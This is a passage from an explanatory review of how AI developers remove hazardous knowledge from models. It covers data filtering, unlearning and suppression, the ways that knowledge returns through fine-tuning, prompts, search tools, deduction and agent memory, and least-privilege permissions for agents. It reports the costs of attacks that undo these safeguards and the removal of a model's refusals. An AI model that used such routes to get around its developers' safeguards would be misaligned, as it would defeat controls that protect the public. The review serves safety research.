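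They then tried two treatments for the labelled tokens. Loss masking changes the usual training loss to

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

where *m*ᵢ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still receives the medical words as context for later words, but training never rewards it for predicting them. Token removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never processes the word at all. Removal makes some sentences incoherent, while masking lets the model learn a little about medical words from their surroundings.

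In models with 521 million weights, token filtering impaired prediction of medical text as much as document filtering did, but impaired prediction of biology text less. The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion weights, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. When asked about bone cysts, one of these models described them as "a type of bacteria".

Rathi and Radford found that token removal made models easier to train to refuse medical questions, although a model that knows no medicine might be expected to recognise such questions poorly. After refusal training, these models refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The models with document filtering generalised poorly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

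### Suppression during pretraining

Filters miss some documents, and a model can learn part of a subject from texts about related subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen their filter by adding deliberately false biology to the training data. This did not help, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. Glarou and Jaggi had more success in *DETER* (2026) with gradient ascent, the simple unlearning method that makes a model worse at predicting chosen text. They applied it throughout pretraining, again with medicine as the stand-in.

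A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content, and Glarou and Jaggi remove the highest-ranked ones until they have taken out 20% of all tokens. They keep the most medical part of this material, equal to 5% of the original tokens, as a forget set. The model then trains normally on the remaining 80%. After every 50 ordinary steps, the algorithm takes one step in the opposite direction on the forget set. In simplified form, this step is

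θ′ = θ + *c* · η · ∇*L*(forget)

where θ stands for the weights, η is the current step size, ∇*L* is the gradient of the loss, and *c* sets the strength of suppression. In most of their models *c* was 5. Gradient ascent tends to damage a finished model's other abilities, but here the ordinary steps keep rebuilding them. Glarou and Jaggi compared it with six more elaborate objectives in their smallest model, and gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general performance.

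A model's apparent ignorance can be a poor guide to how well it resists relearning. Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for learning and suppression, but in one experiment they used shared averages for both. The model with shared averages looked far more ignorant of medicine, with its loss on medical papers rising by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate averages. But nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps, and full recovery took about the same amount of training in both cases. Sharing the averages also severely damaged the model's knowledge of biology.

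Unlike filtering, gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, lets the model learn the hazardous material. During training on that material, the algorithm directs the weight changes to a small, designated part of the model, which the developer removes before release. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, note that this has an advantage over filtering because one training run yields both a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. According to Rathi and Radford, gradient routing may also tolerate imperfect labels, since the model may learn to sort unlabelled material into the right part by itself.

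### What a 7,000-fold slowdown measures

Rathi and Radford's most striking number is a 7,000-fold compute slowdown from token removal, compared with about 30-fold from document filtering. It describes how ignorant the filtered model is before anyone tries to restore it. If *C* is the computation used to train the filtered model, and *C*₀ is the computation with which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss on medical text, then

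slowdown = *C* / *C*₀

For the 1.8-billion-weight model, *C*₀ was about one seven-thousandth of *C*. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of model size. A 7,000-fold reduction in computation therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with roughly 21 million weights, and a 30-fold reduction to one with about 330 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million weights, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending their trend line below the range they tested.

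An attacker does not have to make up this whole difference. The slowdown applies to training from scratch on ordinary web text, little of which is about medicine. The attacker starts with a model that already handles English and biology and can fine-tune it on medical text alone.

In a separate experiment, Rathi and Radford measured recovery by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it matched the unfiltered model's loss. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. At 1.8 billion weights, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and token removal took 13 times as many, a considerable advantage over unlearning but far less than 7,000-fold.

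### Did the 6.9-billion-weight models recover?

O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack with the most steps, 10,000. They fine-tuned their models on the WMDP forget set, the papers from which the exam questions came, in two passes that covered 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps.

O'Brien and colleagues write that all the models improved with fine-tuning, but the filtered ones were "still noticeably worse" than the unfiltered model at the end. A model protected by circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered level after only a little fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues call a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the unfiltered model's after an attack, and they don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data. Maiwald and colleagues later wrote that it took up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance, which suggests that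 the filtered models caught up, but O'Brien and colleagues' study does not report this.

Rebuilding the missing knowledge with this particular attack would therefore take at least 305 million tokens. More passes might have closed the gap or stopped helping. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better attack might have succeeded sooner.

Fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions. This is the clearest sign that filtering and unlearning leave a model in different states.

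### The price of restoring a protein model

Maiwald and colleagues tracked recovery to completion and reported its cost. They studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from words. During training, the algorithm hides some amino acids and the model predicts them. Biologists use such models to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. Many of these models are open, and the developers of two prominent ones, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of training as a safeguard.

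Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, using the design of the existing ESM-2 family. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the training sequences. Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly changed how well they predicted other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld sequences and tested them at intervals. They counted a model as recovered at the first test where it matched or beat the unfiltered model of the same size.

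Models of all sizes recovered. The 3-billion-weight model needed the most compute, between 14 and 24 exaFLOPs, to regain its ability to predict hidden amino acids. One exaFLOP here is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The range is wide because Maiwald and colleagues tested this model only four times during fine-tuning.

To turn operations into money, they assumed rented H100 chips, a type widely used for AI training. An H100 can perform up to 989 × 10¹² operations a second, but real training runs use only part of that speed. With a cautious 34% utilisation, one hour provides

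0.34 × 989 × 10¹² × 3,600 ≈ 1.21 × 10¹⁸ operations

or 1.21 exaFLOPs. Dividing 14 and 24 by 1.21 gives about 12 and 20 hours. At 4 dollars an hour, Maiwald and colleagues put the bill at 47 to 79 dollars. Smaller models cost much less. The 650-million-weight model needed 4.1 to 4.6 exaFLOPs, or about 15 dollars at the same rate.

The restored models seem to be equivalent to the unfiltered ones. When Maiwald and colleagues trained both further on laboratory measurements of mutations, their average scores on unseen viral tests differed by no more than 0.001 on a correlation scale that runs from −1 to 1. Recovery made the restored models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, so chance may account for some of the differences between model sizes.

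They also estimate that O'Brien and colleagues' attack costs about 50 dollars per run. A common approximation, that training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens, gives a similar result. For 6.9 billion weights and 305 million tokens, that is roughly 12.6 exaFLOPs, or a little over ten hours at the speed above. But those 50 dollars bought only a partial recovery, so Maiwald and colleagues' remark that less than 100 dollars would reverse the safeguard goes beyond the evidence.

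### Twenty times harder and still cheap

Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens of biomedical papers a restricted model had to be trained on to match the unfiltered model's loss on other biomedical papers. For their largest model, with about a billion weights, undoing document filtering alone took 0.10 million tokens. Applying RMU after document filtering raised this to 0.15 million, and token filtering took 0.23 million. With suppression during pretraining, it took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with document filtering alone.

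Suppression had little effect on the model's general performance, though it reduced performance in biology somewhat more than filtering did. Its advantage over token filtering depends on the test. On medical exam questions, the suppressed model scored lower than the document-filtered model throughout a longer attack, but by the end it scored about the same as the token-filtered model.

In absolute terms, 2.09 million tokens is very little, equal to 0.010% of the model's training text. By the 6*ND* formula, processing them takes about 0.013 exaFLOPs, which is less than 40 seconds on one H100 and costs about four cents. One safeguard can therefore cost 20 times as much to undo as another and still be no financial obstacle, because undoing the weaker one costs a fraction of a cent. Glarou and Jaggi also call these budgets small.

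O'Brien and colleagues say much the same about their own result. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run more, so a few thousand further steps add little expense. For an attacker who has never fine-tuned a model, the hard part is getting the first step to run. After that, a tenfold increase in steps matters only if the original run was expensive.

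### Different meanings of recovery

The studies' token counts differ by a factor of thousands, partly because their authors looked for different signs of recovery.

| Study | Largest restricted model | Test of recovery | Training needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Score on biology questions | More than 305 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Loss on medical papers | 1.5 to 13 times as many tokens as after RMU |
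| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 14 to 24 exaFLOPs |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens after filtering, 2.09 million after suppression |

A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, which is too little to teach anyone medicine. In Glarou and Jaggi's test, the fine-tuning text and the test text came from the same collection of papers, so the filtered model could probably lower its loss a good deal by picking up the papers' style and common vocabulary, without learning many medical facts. Exam questions are a stricter test because answering them requires the facts. The unfiltered models also had different amounts of knowledge, and a model with less is easier to match. Glarou and Jaggi's counts are therefore useful for comparing methods within their study, but they don't show that a hundred thousand tokens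 can restore a working knowledge of medicine.

Results can differ even between studies that use the same test. Rathi and Radford's ratios imply that undoing token removal took almost nine times as many tokens as undoing document filtering. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, it took about twice as many. Part of the difference may be because Glarou and Jaggi used a smaller model and chose how much text to filter so that the methods would do similar damage to general performance.

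### Access to data

The prices above leave out the cost of finding suitable text, which O'Brien and colleagues think may become the main obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 papers that experts had already selected, and the WMDP datasets and questions had cost more than $200,000 to make. They estimate that assembling a good training set might take an attacker considerable expert effort and tens of thousands of dollars, which is hundreds of times the price of the computing. The estimate is rough because nobody has measured how recovery depends on the quality of the data, and a less carefully selected set might be enough.

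The obstacle is also much lower in some fields. Protein sequences are mostly in public databases, so Maiwald and colleagues consider it reasonable to ignore the cost of data in their case. Medical papers are easy to obtain too. Filtering offers the most protection where the knowledge is scarce or scattered and only a specialist can recognise it, and little where the developer has removed a well-organised public collection that anyone can download and add back.

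One result from Maiwald and colleagues is encouraging for people who want to restrict data. When they filtered out only some families of viruses, performance dropped mainly on those families, and training on the others did not make up for it. This suggests that if access to a sensitive dataset can be controlled, an attacker can't easily substitute a similar one.

### What changes with scale

Filtering has a stronger effect on larger models. The slowdown Rathi and Radford measured grew with every increase in computation, and Maiwald and colleagues report that Roland and colleagues (2026) saw the same trend in language models with up to 5 billion weights. In the protein models, the effect grew because unfiltered models improved faster with size than filtered ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations rose by 0.196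 without filtering, but by 0.071 when all viral proteins were left out of training. On other proteins, both kinds of model improved equally.

Recovery also takes more computation in larger models, partly because each token takes more computation to process. Maiwald and colleagues write that larger models need more tokens as well. Converting their results back into tokens with their own formula gives about 0.26 to 0.39 billion for the model with 150 million weights, 0.92 to 1.05 billion for the one with 650 million, and 0.79 to 1.31 billion for the one with 3 billion. The number clearly rises from the smallest model to the middle one, but the ranges for the middle and largest models overlap. The largest model may therefore need more computation than the middle one only because each token takes more to process.

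In Glarou and Jaggi's models, undoing document filtering did not take more tokens as model size increased. It took 0.13 million tokens at 113 million weights and 0.10 million at about a billion. The number of tokens rose steeply only for suppression, from 0.39 to 2.09 million, but the largest model had a weaker suppression setting, so the results aren't strictly comparable across sizes.

Rathi and Radford appear to contradict Maiwald and colleagues, because they found that larger models need less fine-tuning relative to pretraining. Much of the conflict comes from the denominator. The cost per token is about the same in fine-tuning and pretraining, so

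share of pretraining = fine-tuning tokens / pretraining tokens

Rathi and Radford increased the amount of pretraining text in proportion to model size. If recovery took the same number of fine-tuning tokens at every size, those tokens as a share of pretraining tokens would fall tenfold whenever the model became ten times larger. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so their share rises whenever the number of fine-tuning tokens does. The falling share in the first study is therefore compatible with the rising share in the second. The total amount of training needed for recovery matters more to an attacker than either share.

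The largest model in these tests had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than a leading commercial model. Several AI companies say they filter hazardous material from their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none had published what it removed or how much difference the filtering made. As a simple extrapolation, if a model with a trillion weights also needed a billion tokens to recover, the 6*ND* formula gives 6,000 exaFLOPs, or about 20,000 dollars at Maiwald and colleagues' rates. That would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group. The real cost could be much higher if the number of tokens needed keeps rising with model size.

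It could also be lower. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of scale may reverse at some point, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful in the prompt.

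## Looking up or working out the missing knowledge

A language model can use facts that its weights don't contain by reading them in its prompt or deriving them from other information it has. Neither method requires training, only a few searches or some extra tokens of reasoning, so ordinary users and agents themselves can use both.

### Supplying the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could get missing knowledge by reading. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts from the WMDP forget set. They asked for questions that an expert should be able to answer unaided, but that a non-expert should find hard alone and trivial with the abstract. The models took a closed-book version of the test, which gave only the question, and an open-book version, which also put the abstract in the prompt.

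The unfiltered model did well on the open-book version, and so did the models trained on filtered data. Filtering had kept the facts out of those models' weights without affecting their ability to read. Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, since models with circuit breaking were less likely to answer correctly even when the text they were given contained the answer. This is probably because the technique disrupts how a model processes hazardous text, wherever that text comes from.

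But none of the defences survived an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book test, probably because a little fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the abstract supplies what filtering left out. Someone who holds the weights can both fine-tune the model and give it the abstract, so using the two safeguards together helps mainly against people who can do only one.

The open-book test is easy in one respect. The right passage is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to find it, judge whether to trust it or combine it with other sources. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a company running a filtered model on its own servers can make use of the weakness. It could connect the model to a database of sensitive papers only for users it trusts.

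### Why perfect unlearning would not be enough

A year before that experiment, Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argued in *UnUnlearning* that knowledge removed from the weights can return through the prompt, however well the removal works. They consider exact unlearning, the most complete removal possible, which produces a model equivalent to one that never trained on the forget set. Even that model can learn in context, meaning it can pick up a new concept or task from a description in its prompt.

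In an example from Shumailov and colleagues, a model has learned some basic features, which they call axioms: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. It has also learned concepts built from these features, which they call theorems. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail. A tiger is a big, striped cat. A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops. Suppose the developer forbids all reasoning about tigers and removes the concept perfectly. A user can then define a new word as "a big, striped cat", and the model can reason about tigers under the new name. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "big" or "striped" as well, and the model would then lose the concept of a zebra.

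In their notation, *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the unlearned one and *X̂* is the forbidden material. The claim is that a suitable prompt makes the two behave alike:

*M*(*X̂*) ≈ *M̂*(prompt + *X̂*)

Shumailov and colleagues argued this without running an experiment. The open-book test supports part of their argument, since filtered models come close to the ideal of never having seen the material. But the test doesn't show that a user can rebuild a complex skill from a description. Defining a tiger takes one sentence, while describing an advanced technique might take hundreds of pages, which the user would already need to have.

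Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect, because whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context. Users can even learn from a refusal, since it can confirm that their question touches on something dangerous.

### Agents that search

An agent can fetch the missing text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much knowledge this restores in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to unlearn facts about public figures. They used gradient ascent, NPO, direct preference optimization, which trains the model to prefer a different answer, and refusal tuning, which trains it to decline. They then tested the model alone and as an agent with external tools such as web search, and scored each answer by how much of the reference answer's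 wording it contained in the same order.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | With tools, after training against recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 45.8 | 61.1 | 51.6 |
| Direct preference optimization | 51.1 | 67.1 | 53.9 |
| Refusal tuning | 42.9 | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 47.5 |

Every unlearned model scored higher with tools than the original model did without them, but none matched the original model when it had the same tools. Tools narrowed the gap from 13.1 points to 6.0 for the model unlearned with NPO, but widened it slightly, from 11.9 to 13.5, for the one unlearned with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent may have made the model worse at searching or at using what it found. In a second test, on the content of copyrighted books, NPO cut the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it back to 29.8.

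The last column shows an attempted remedy. Chen and colleagues placed the unlearned models in simulated environments with search tools and trained them by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its behaviour. When a question concerned a forgotten fact, the model earned 1 point for refusing or giving an uninformative reply, lost half a point for searching for the answer without finding it, and lost 2 points for revealing it. On other questions, the model earned rewards for correct answers and sensible tool use, so that it would not simply stop searching.

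This brought NPO's score with tools down to 47.5, close to its score without them. The NPO model's score on related facts that it should have kept also fell, from 60.6 to 55.8, but the models treated with gradient ascent and direct preference optimization improved slightly on such facts. The remedy is a form of suppression, because it trains the model not to look for certain things. Chen and colleagues assume an adversary who chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't fine-tune the model. Tang and Khanna quickly reversed a trained behaviour with ten examples, so someone with the weights could probably reverse this one too.

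An agent may also keep forgotten facts in its own files. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, point out that many agents save conversations, summaries and user profiles between tasks. A private fact can pass from a conversation into a summary and from there into a search index, so deleting the original record leaves copies. They therefore define forgetting for the whole agent *A*, by the easiest route to the fact:

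Rec(*A*) = max over *c* and *α* of the average of *S*(*A*, *c*, *α*)

Here *c* is the set-up (the model alone, with memory or with tools), *α* is the questioner's strategy, and *S* measures how much of the forgotten fact comes out. The average is over questions about the forgotten material. Because the formula takes the maximum, the agent fails if even one route recovers the forgotten material, however thoroughly the developer has removed it from the weights.

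### What the model adds to a search engine

O'Brien and colleagues reply to all of this in a footnote. They argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could use the tool directly, so a model that reads the text out probably offers little extra help. Their own questions fit this argument well, because they were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract.

The reply that a person could have looked up the same page is weaker when the text is hard to understand or the answer is scattered across many papers. A person may then need help to recognise what matters, and a model can read far more pages in an hour. The reply also depends on there being a person who wants the answer. Some controls exist to stop an agent from doing something on its own initiative, and it makes no difference to those whether a person could have found the information.

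OpenAI ran an unusually thorough test of what browsing adds. Before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to make the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They first used reinforcement learning to cut the model's refusal rate to nearly 0%. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialised questions by alternating between reasoning and web browsing.

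The model's biology scores rose substantially, and Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the model no longer refusing requests and to browsing. It still beat o3, a leading closed OpenAI model of the time, on only one of four internal biology tests, by one point, and trailed it on the other three. It also stayed below human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. One test of this skill used protocols that experts had written from their own work and that were not available online, so the model could not look up the answers.

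In cybersecurity, browsing hardly helped. The model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Most failures came from weak general skills. For example, the model mismanaged its time or abandoned a promising approach too early.

To test skill fairly, Wallace and colleagues blocked every website they could find with solutions to the test problems, so the 4% figure measures the value of background reading. Looking things up should help much more often when the complete answer is online and unblocked. The finding about weak general skills is also dated, because agents have become considerably better at long tasks since 2025.

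The same study compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar closed model, which provided a small natural experiment on data filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but not in o4-mini's. After training both models not to refuse, Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini. Halving a model's exposure to a subject evidently reduces its ability much less than removing the subject does.

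### Deducing a deleted fact

Working out a missing fact requires premises, and most unlearning methods leave these in place. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with an invented family. A developer makes a model forget that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. The model still knows that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross. Anyone who obtains those two facts can infer the third. (The rule ignores stepchildren, which is acceptable in an invented family tree.)

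To state the problem exactly, let *K* be the set of facts a model knows and *R* a set of rules for drawing conclusions. The deductive closure Ω(*K*, *R*) is the smallest set that contains *K* and to which the rules can add nothing new. In other words, it is everything the model knows together with everything that follows. If unlearning removes the facts *U*, then the target fact *k* is deeply unlearned only if

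*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

where *K* \ *U* is what remains. Ordinary unlearning requires only that *k* itself is no longer in *K* \ *U*.

To forget deeply who Camila's child is, the model must also lose one of the other two facts. If Wyatt has a brother whose mother is Camila, the developer must block that route to the answer too. A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal blocks every route, with no fact removed unnecessarily. There are often many such sets, because the developer can block each route by removing different facts. Finding the best one can be computationally infeasible, so Wu and colleagues use an approximate search.

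They built a dataset of 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules. After fine-tuning four language models on these facts, they tried to make each model deeply unlearn a single relationship, and repeated this for 55 different relationships. They scored four unlearning methods on two measures:

recall = |*U* ∩ *U*\*| / |*U*\*|

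accuracy = |(*K* \ *U*\*) \ *U*| / |*K* \ *U*\*|

*U*\* is the minimal set that the method came closest to removing in full. Recall is the share of that set that the model forgot, and accuracy is the share of all other facts it kept.

No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any of the models. The best accuracy at a recall of at least 0.8 was 0.77, from gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B. If the minimal set contains ten facts, this means losing about 160 of the other 690 facts to forget one. A recall of 0.8 may also leave facts from which the deleted one can be worked out. Forgetting only the target fact was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little damage.

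The facts lost unintentionally were mostly about other family relationships, while biographical facts survived better. As in the tiger and zebra example, the facts closest to the forbidden one are the hardest to keep. The three best methods worked better on the two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, than on two with about 1.5 billion. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models represent the connections between facts more fully, so that related facts are forgotten together. If this pattern holds for even larger models, it would help the developer.

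Families are an extreme case, since almost every relationship follows from several others. Scientific facts are rarely so redundant. But family trees also have a known and complete set of rules, which makes it possible to calculate which facts to remove. Nobody has such a set of rules for chemistry or computer security, so a developer can't compute everything that follows from what a real model knows.

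Later work has extended both the tests and the methods. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether forgotten facts return through six types of inference, including replacing a name with an alias or an equivalent description. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) finds which supporting premises to cut by working backwards from the fact to be forgotten.

### Combining facts from memory and from the prompt

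The definition of deductive closure assumes a perfect reasoner, but actual models often fail to combine two facts they know. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) tested a model on questions that require two steps, from A to B and from B to C. Accuracy was 14% when the model had not memorised the first relation beforehand and 36% when it had done so thoroughly. With both facts in the prompt, accuracy was 95%.

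A model that struggles to combine facts stored in its weights may combine them easily once they appear as text. An agent can produce that text by searching for a missing premise, or by writing down what it remembers and reasoning from its notes. Reasoning models routinely do the second, since they write out intermediate steps before answering. They should therefore be better than the 36% figure suggests at deducing facts that follow from what they know.

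For models that write out their reasoning, unlearning also has to cover that reasoning. *REDaCT* (2026) aims to prevent forgotten information from being revealed or indirectly reconstructed in either the reasoning or the final answer. A test that checks only final answers could miss a model that works out the forbidden fact in its reasoning but leaves it out of the answer.

It is less clear how often extra reasoning yields facts that a model never learned. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes several ways reasoning could improve factual answers. It might help the model recall a stored fact that it can't easily reach, or help it derive the fact from others. In an example of derivation, a model looks for a club connected with the band Oasis. It recalls that the band formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a famous Manchester club in the 1990s, and that emerging bands played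 early gigs there. These facts make the Boardwalk a good guess, and it is the right answer, but they don't prove it.

The paper concludes that reasoning mainly helps recall. If so, longer reasoning threatens unlearning more than it threatens data filtering, because unlearning often leaves the facts in the weights, while filtering keeps them out. However, the study used ordinary factual questions, and nobody seems to have repeated it on unlearned and filtered versions of the same model.

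### Hints scattered across the training data

A filter can remove every document that states a fact but leave documents that hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can piece such hints together during training, which it calls inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out of context" means that the evidence is in the training data but not in the prompt.

In one of five tasks, a model was trained on documents that contained only indirect evidence about an unnamed city. It could then identify the city as Paris and use this to answer further questions, without written reasoning or examples in the prompt. Other models, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could determine whether the coin was biased. Models trained on pairs (*x*, *f*(*x*)) could define the function *f* and compute its inverse.

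These results show that a model can still learn a fact after explicit statements of it are removed from the training data. But the hidden facts were simple, and the researchers had supplied training data that pointed to them. On a real subject, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues scored at chance when they could not compare the answer choices. This suggests that a model with 6.9 billion weights infers few if any of the missing facts from the remaining text. A much larger model might infer more from the same text.

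### Facts that reasoning can't supply

Reasoning can recover only what follows from the available premises, and many useful facts don't follow from anything a model is likely to know. Birth years in the dataset of Wu and colleagues are a harmless example, since a mother's birth year limits when her child could have been born but doesn't determine the year. Measured values in science are often similar. Theory may give a range for the strength of a new alloy, but someone has to make and test the alloy to find the actual value.

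More computation doesn't remove this limit. Wallace and colleagues had many copies of their model answer the same biology questions independently and took the most common answer, but scores on practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting did not improve. Voting can correct random errors, but it can't supply a fact that all the copies lack. Longer reasoning by one copy might do somewhat better than voting, though it faces the same limit.

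An agent can work out missing knowledge by experiment if it is able to run the experiment. This is often easy in software, because the agent can run a program and see what happens. Missing knowledge is therefore a weaker barrier when it concerns how a program behaves than when it concerns a material or a cell, where each trial takes equipment and time. A developer who filters out computer security texts should expect an agent with a working computer to rediscover some of their contents by trial and error.

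### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomised trial to study the difference between knowing what to do in a laboratory and being able to do it. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks, between June and August 2025, to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants worked alone and received only safety training, a short course on using language models and a description of each goal.

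One group could use the internet, with language models blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous topics. The trial therefore directly tests the search-engine reply by comparing internet access with and without a model's help.

The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group, a difference well within chance. The groups also did not differ statistically significantly on any single task, although 68.8% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

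So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after seeing the data. They estimated that language models raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

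The participants had two kinds of difficulty. In the task that required assembling pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These were failures of knowledge and reasoning, and newer models may well make fewer of them. The other difficulties were with handling and observation, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration teaches such skills better than text.

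Manual skill may still be a weaker barrier than experts assume. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, which was much better than Hong and colleagues had expected. But the trial left out some of the work of a real project, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one process.

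The trial is good evidence that access to a model with a lot of relevant knowledge did not give most novices the corresponding capability in 2025. It is weaker evidence about experienced people, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### What remains untested on 2026 models

No published trial has repeated this experiment with the leading models of 2026, so nobody knows whether novices would now do better. The tests of reading and deduction did not use models close to the current frontier. The filtered models in the open-book test had 6.9 billion weights, the largest models in the deep unlearning experiments had 8 billion, and the search results in the table come from a model with 4 billion.

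This gap matters little for reading, because even small models could use a passage in the prompt, and larger ones read better. Any removal of knowledge therefore also requires restricting what an agent can search. But the gap matters a great deal for reasoning. The decisive experiment would be to train a frontier-sized model without some harmless subject, give it plenty of time to reason but no search tool, and compare its answers with those of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. No company has reported doing this.

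## Least-privilege permissions for agents that use tools

An agent can look up or deduce much of the knowledge that its developer removes, but it can't deduce a long random password. Permissions limit what the agent can do with whatever it knows. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its task needs, goes back to a 1975 paper on computer security by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder.

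### Why agents strain the principle

A payroll program performs the same few operations every month, so its developer can list the permissions it needs. An agent may summarise emails in the morning and repair a website in the afternoon, and it often discovers what a task requires only after starting it. A fixed set of permissions that covers every task will usually exceed what any one task needs. Noyan (2026) writes in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that many companies nonetheless give an agent every credential its role might require, as they do with employees. This was a compromise for employees, because nobody could adjust a person's permissions for each piece of work.

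It is also harder to tell whose authority an agent is using than it is with ordinary software, which ties permission to a logged-in user and a particular transaction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that planning steps, retrieved documents and sub-agents can separate an agent's action from the original request. The agent can then become a "confused deputy", a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who has no right to it.

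Developers can avoid broad grants by having the agent ask the user before each action, but Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) warn in *MiniScope* that constant prompts interrupt people and cause decision fatigue. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of those approvals may have been correct, but a user who approves almost every request offers little protection against the ones that should be denied.

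Guidance published in July 2026, after an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, makes least privilege the first of ten principles for managing agents. Under the guidance, an agent's permissions should change to fit its current task and grow only with explicit authorisation, whereas traditional practice often sets a program's minimum permissions once. China's industry ministry similarly tells companies not to run agents with administrator privileges. None of this advice is yet enforceable regulation.

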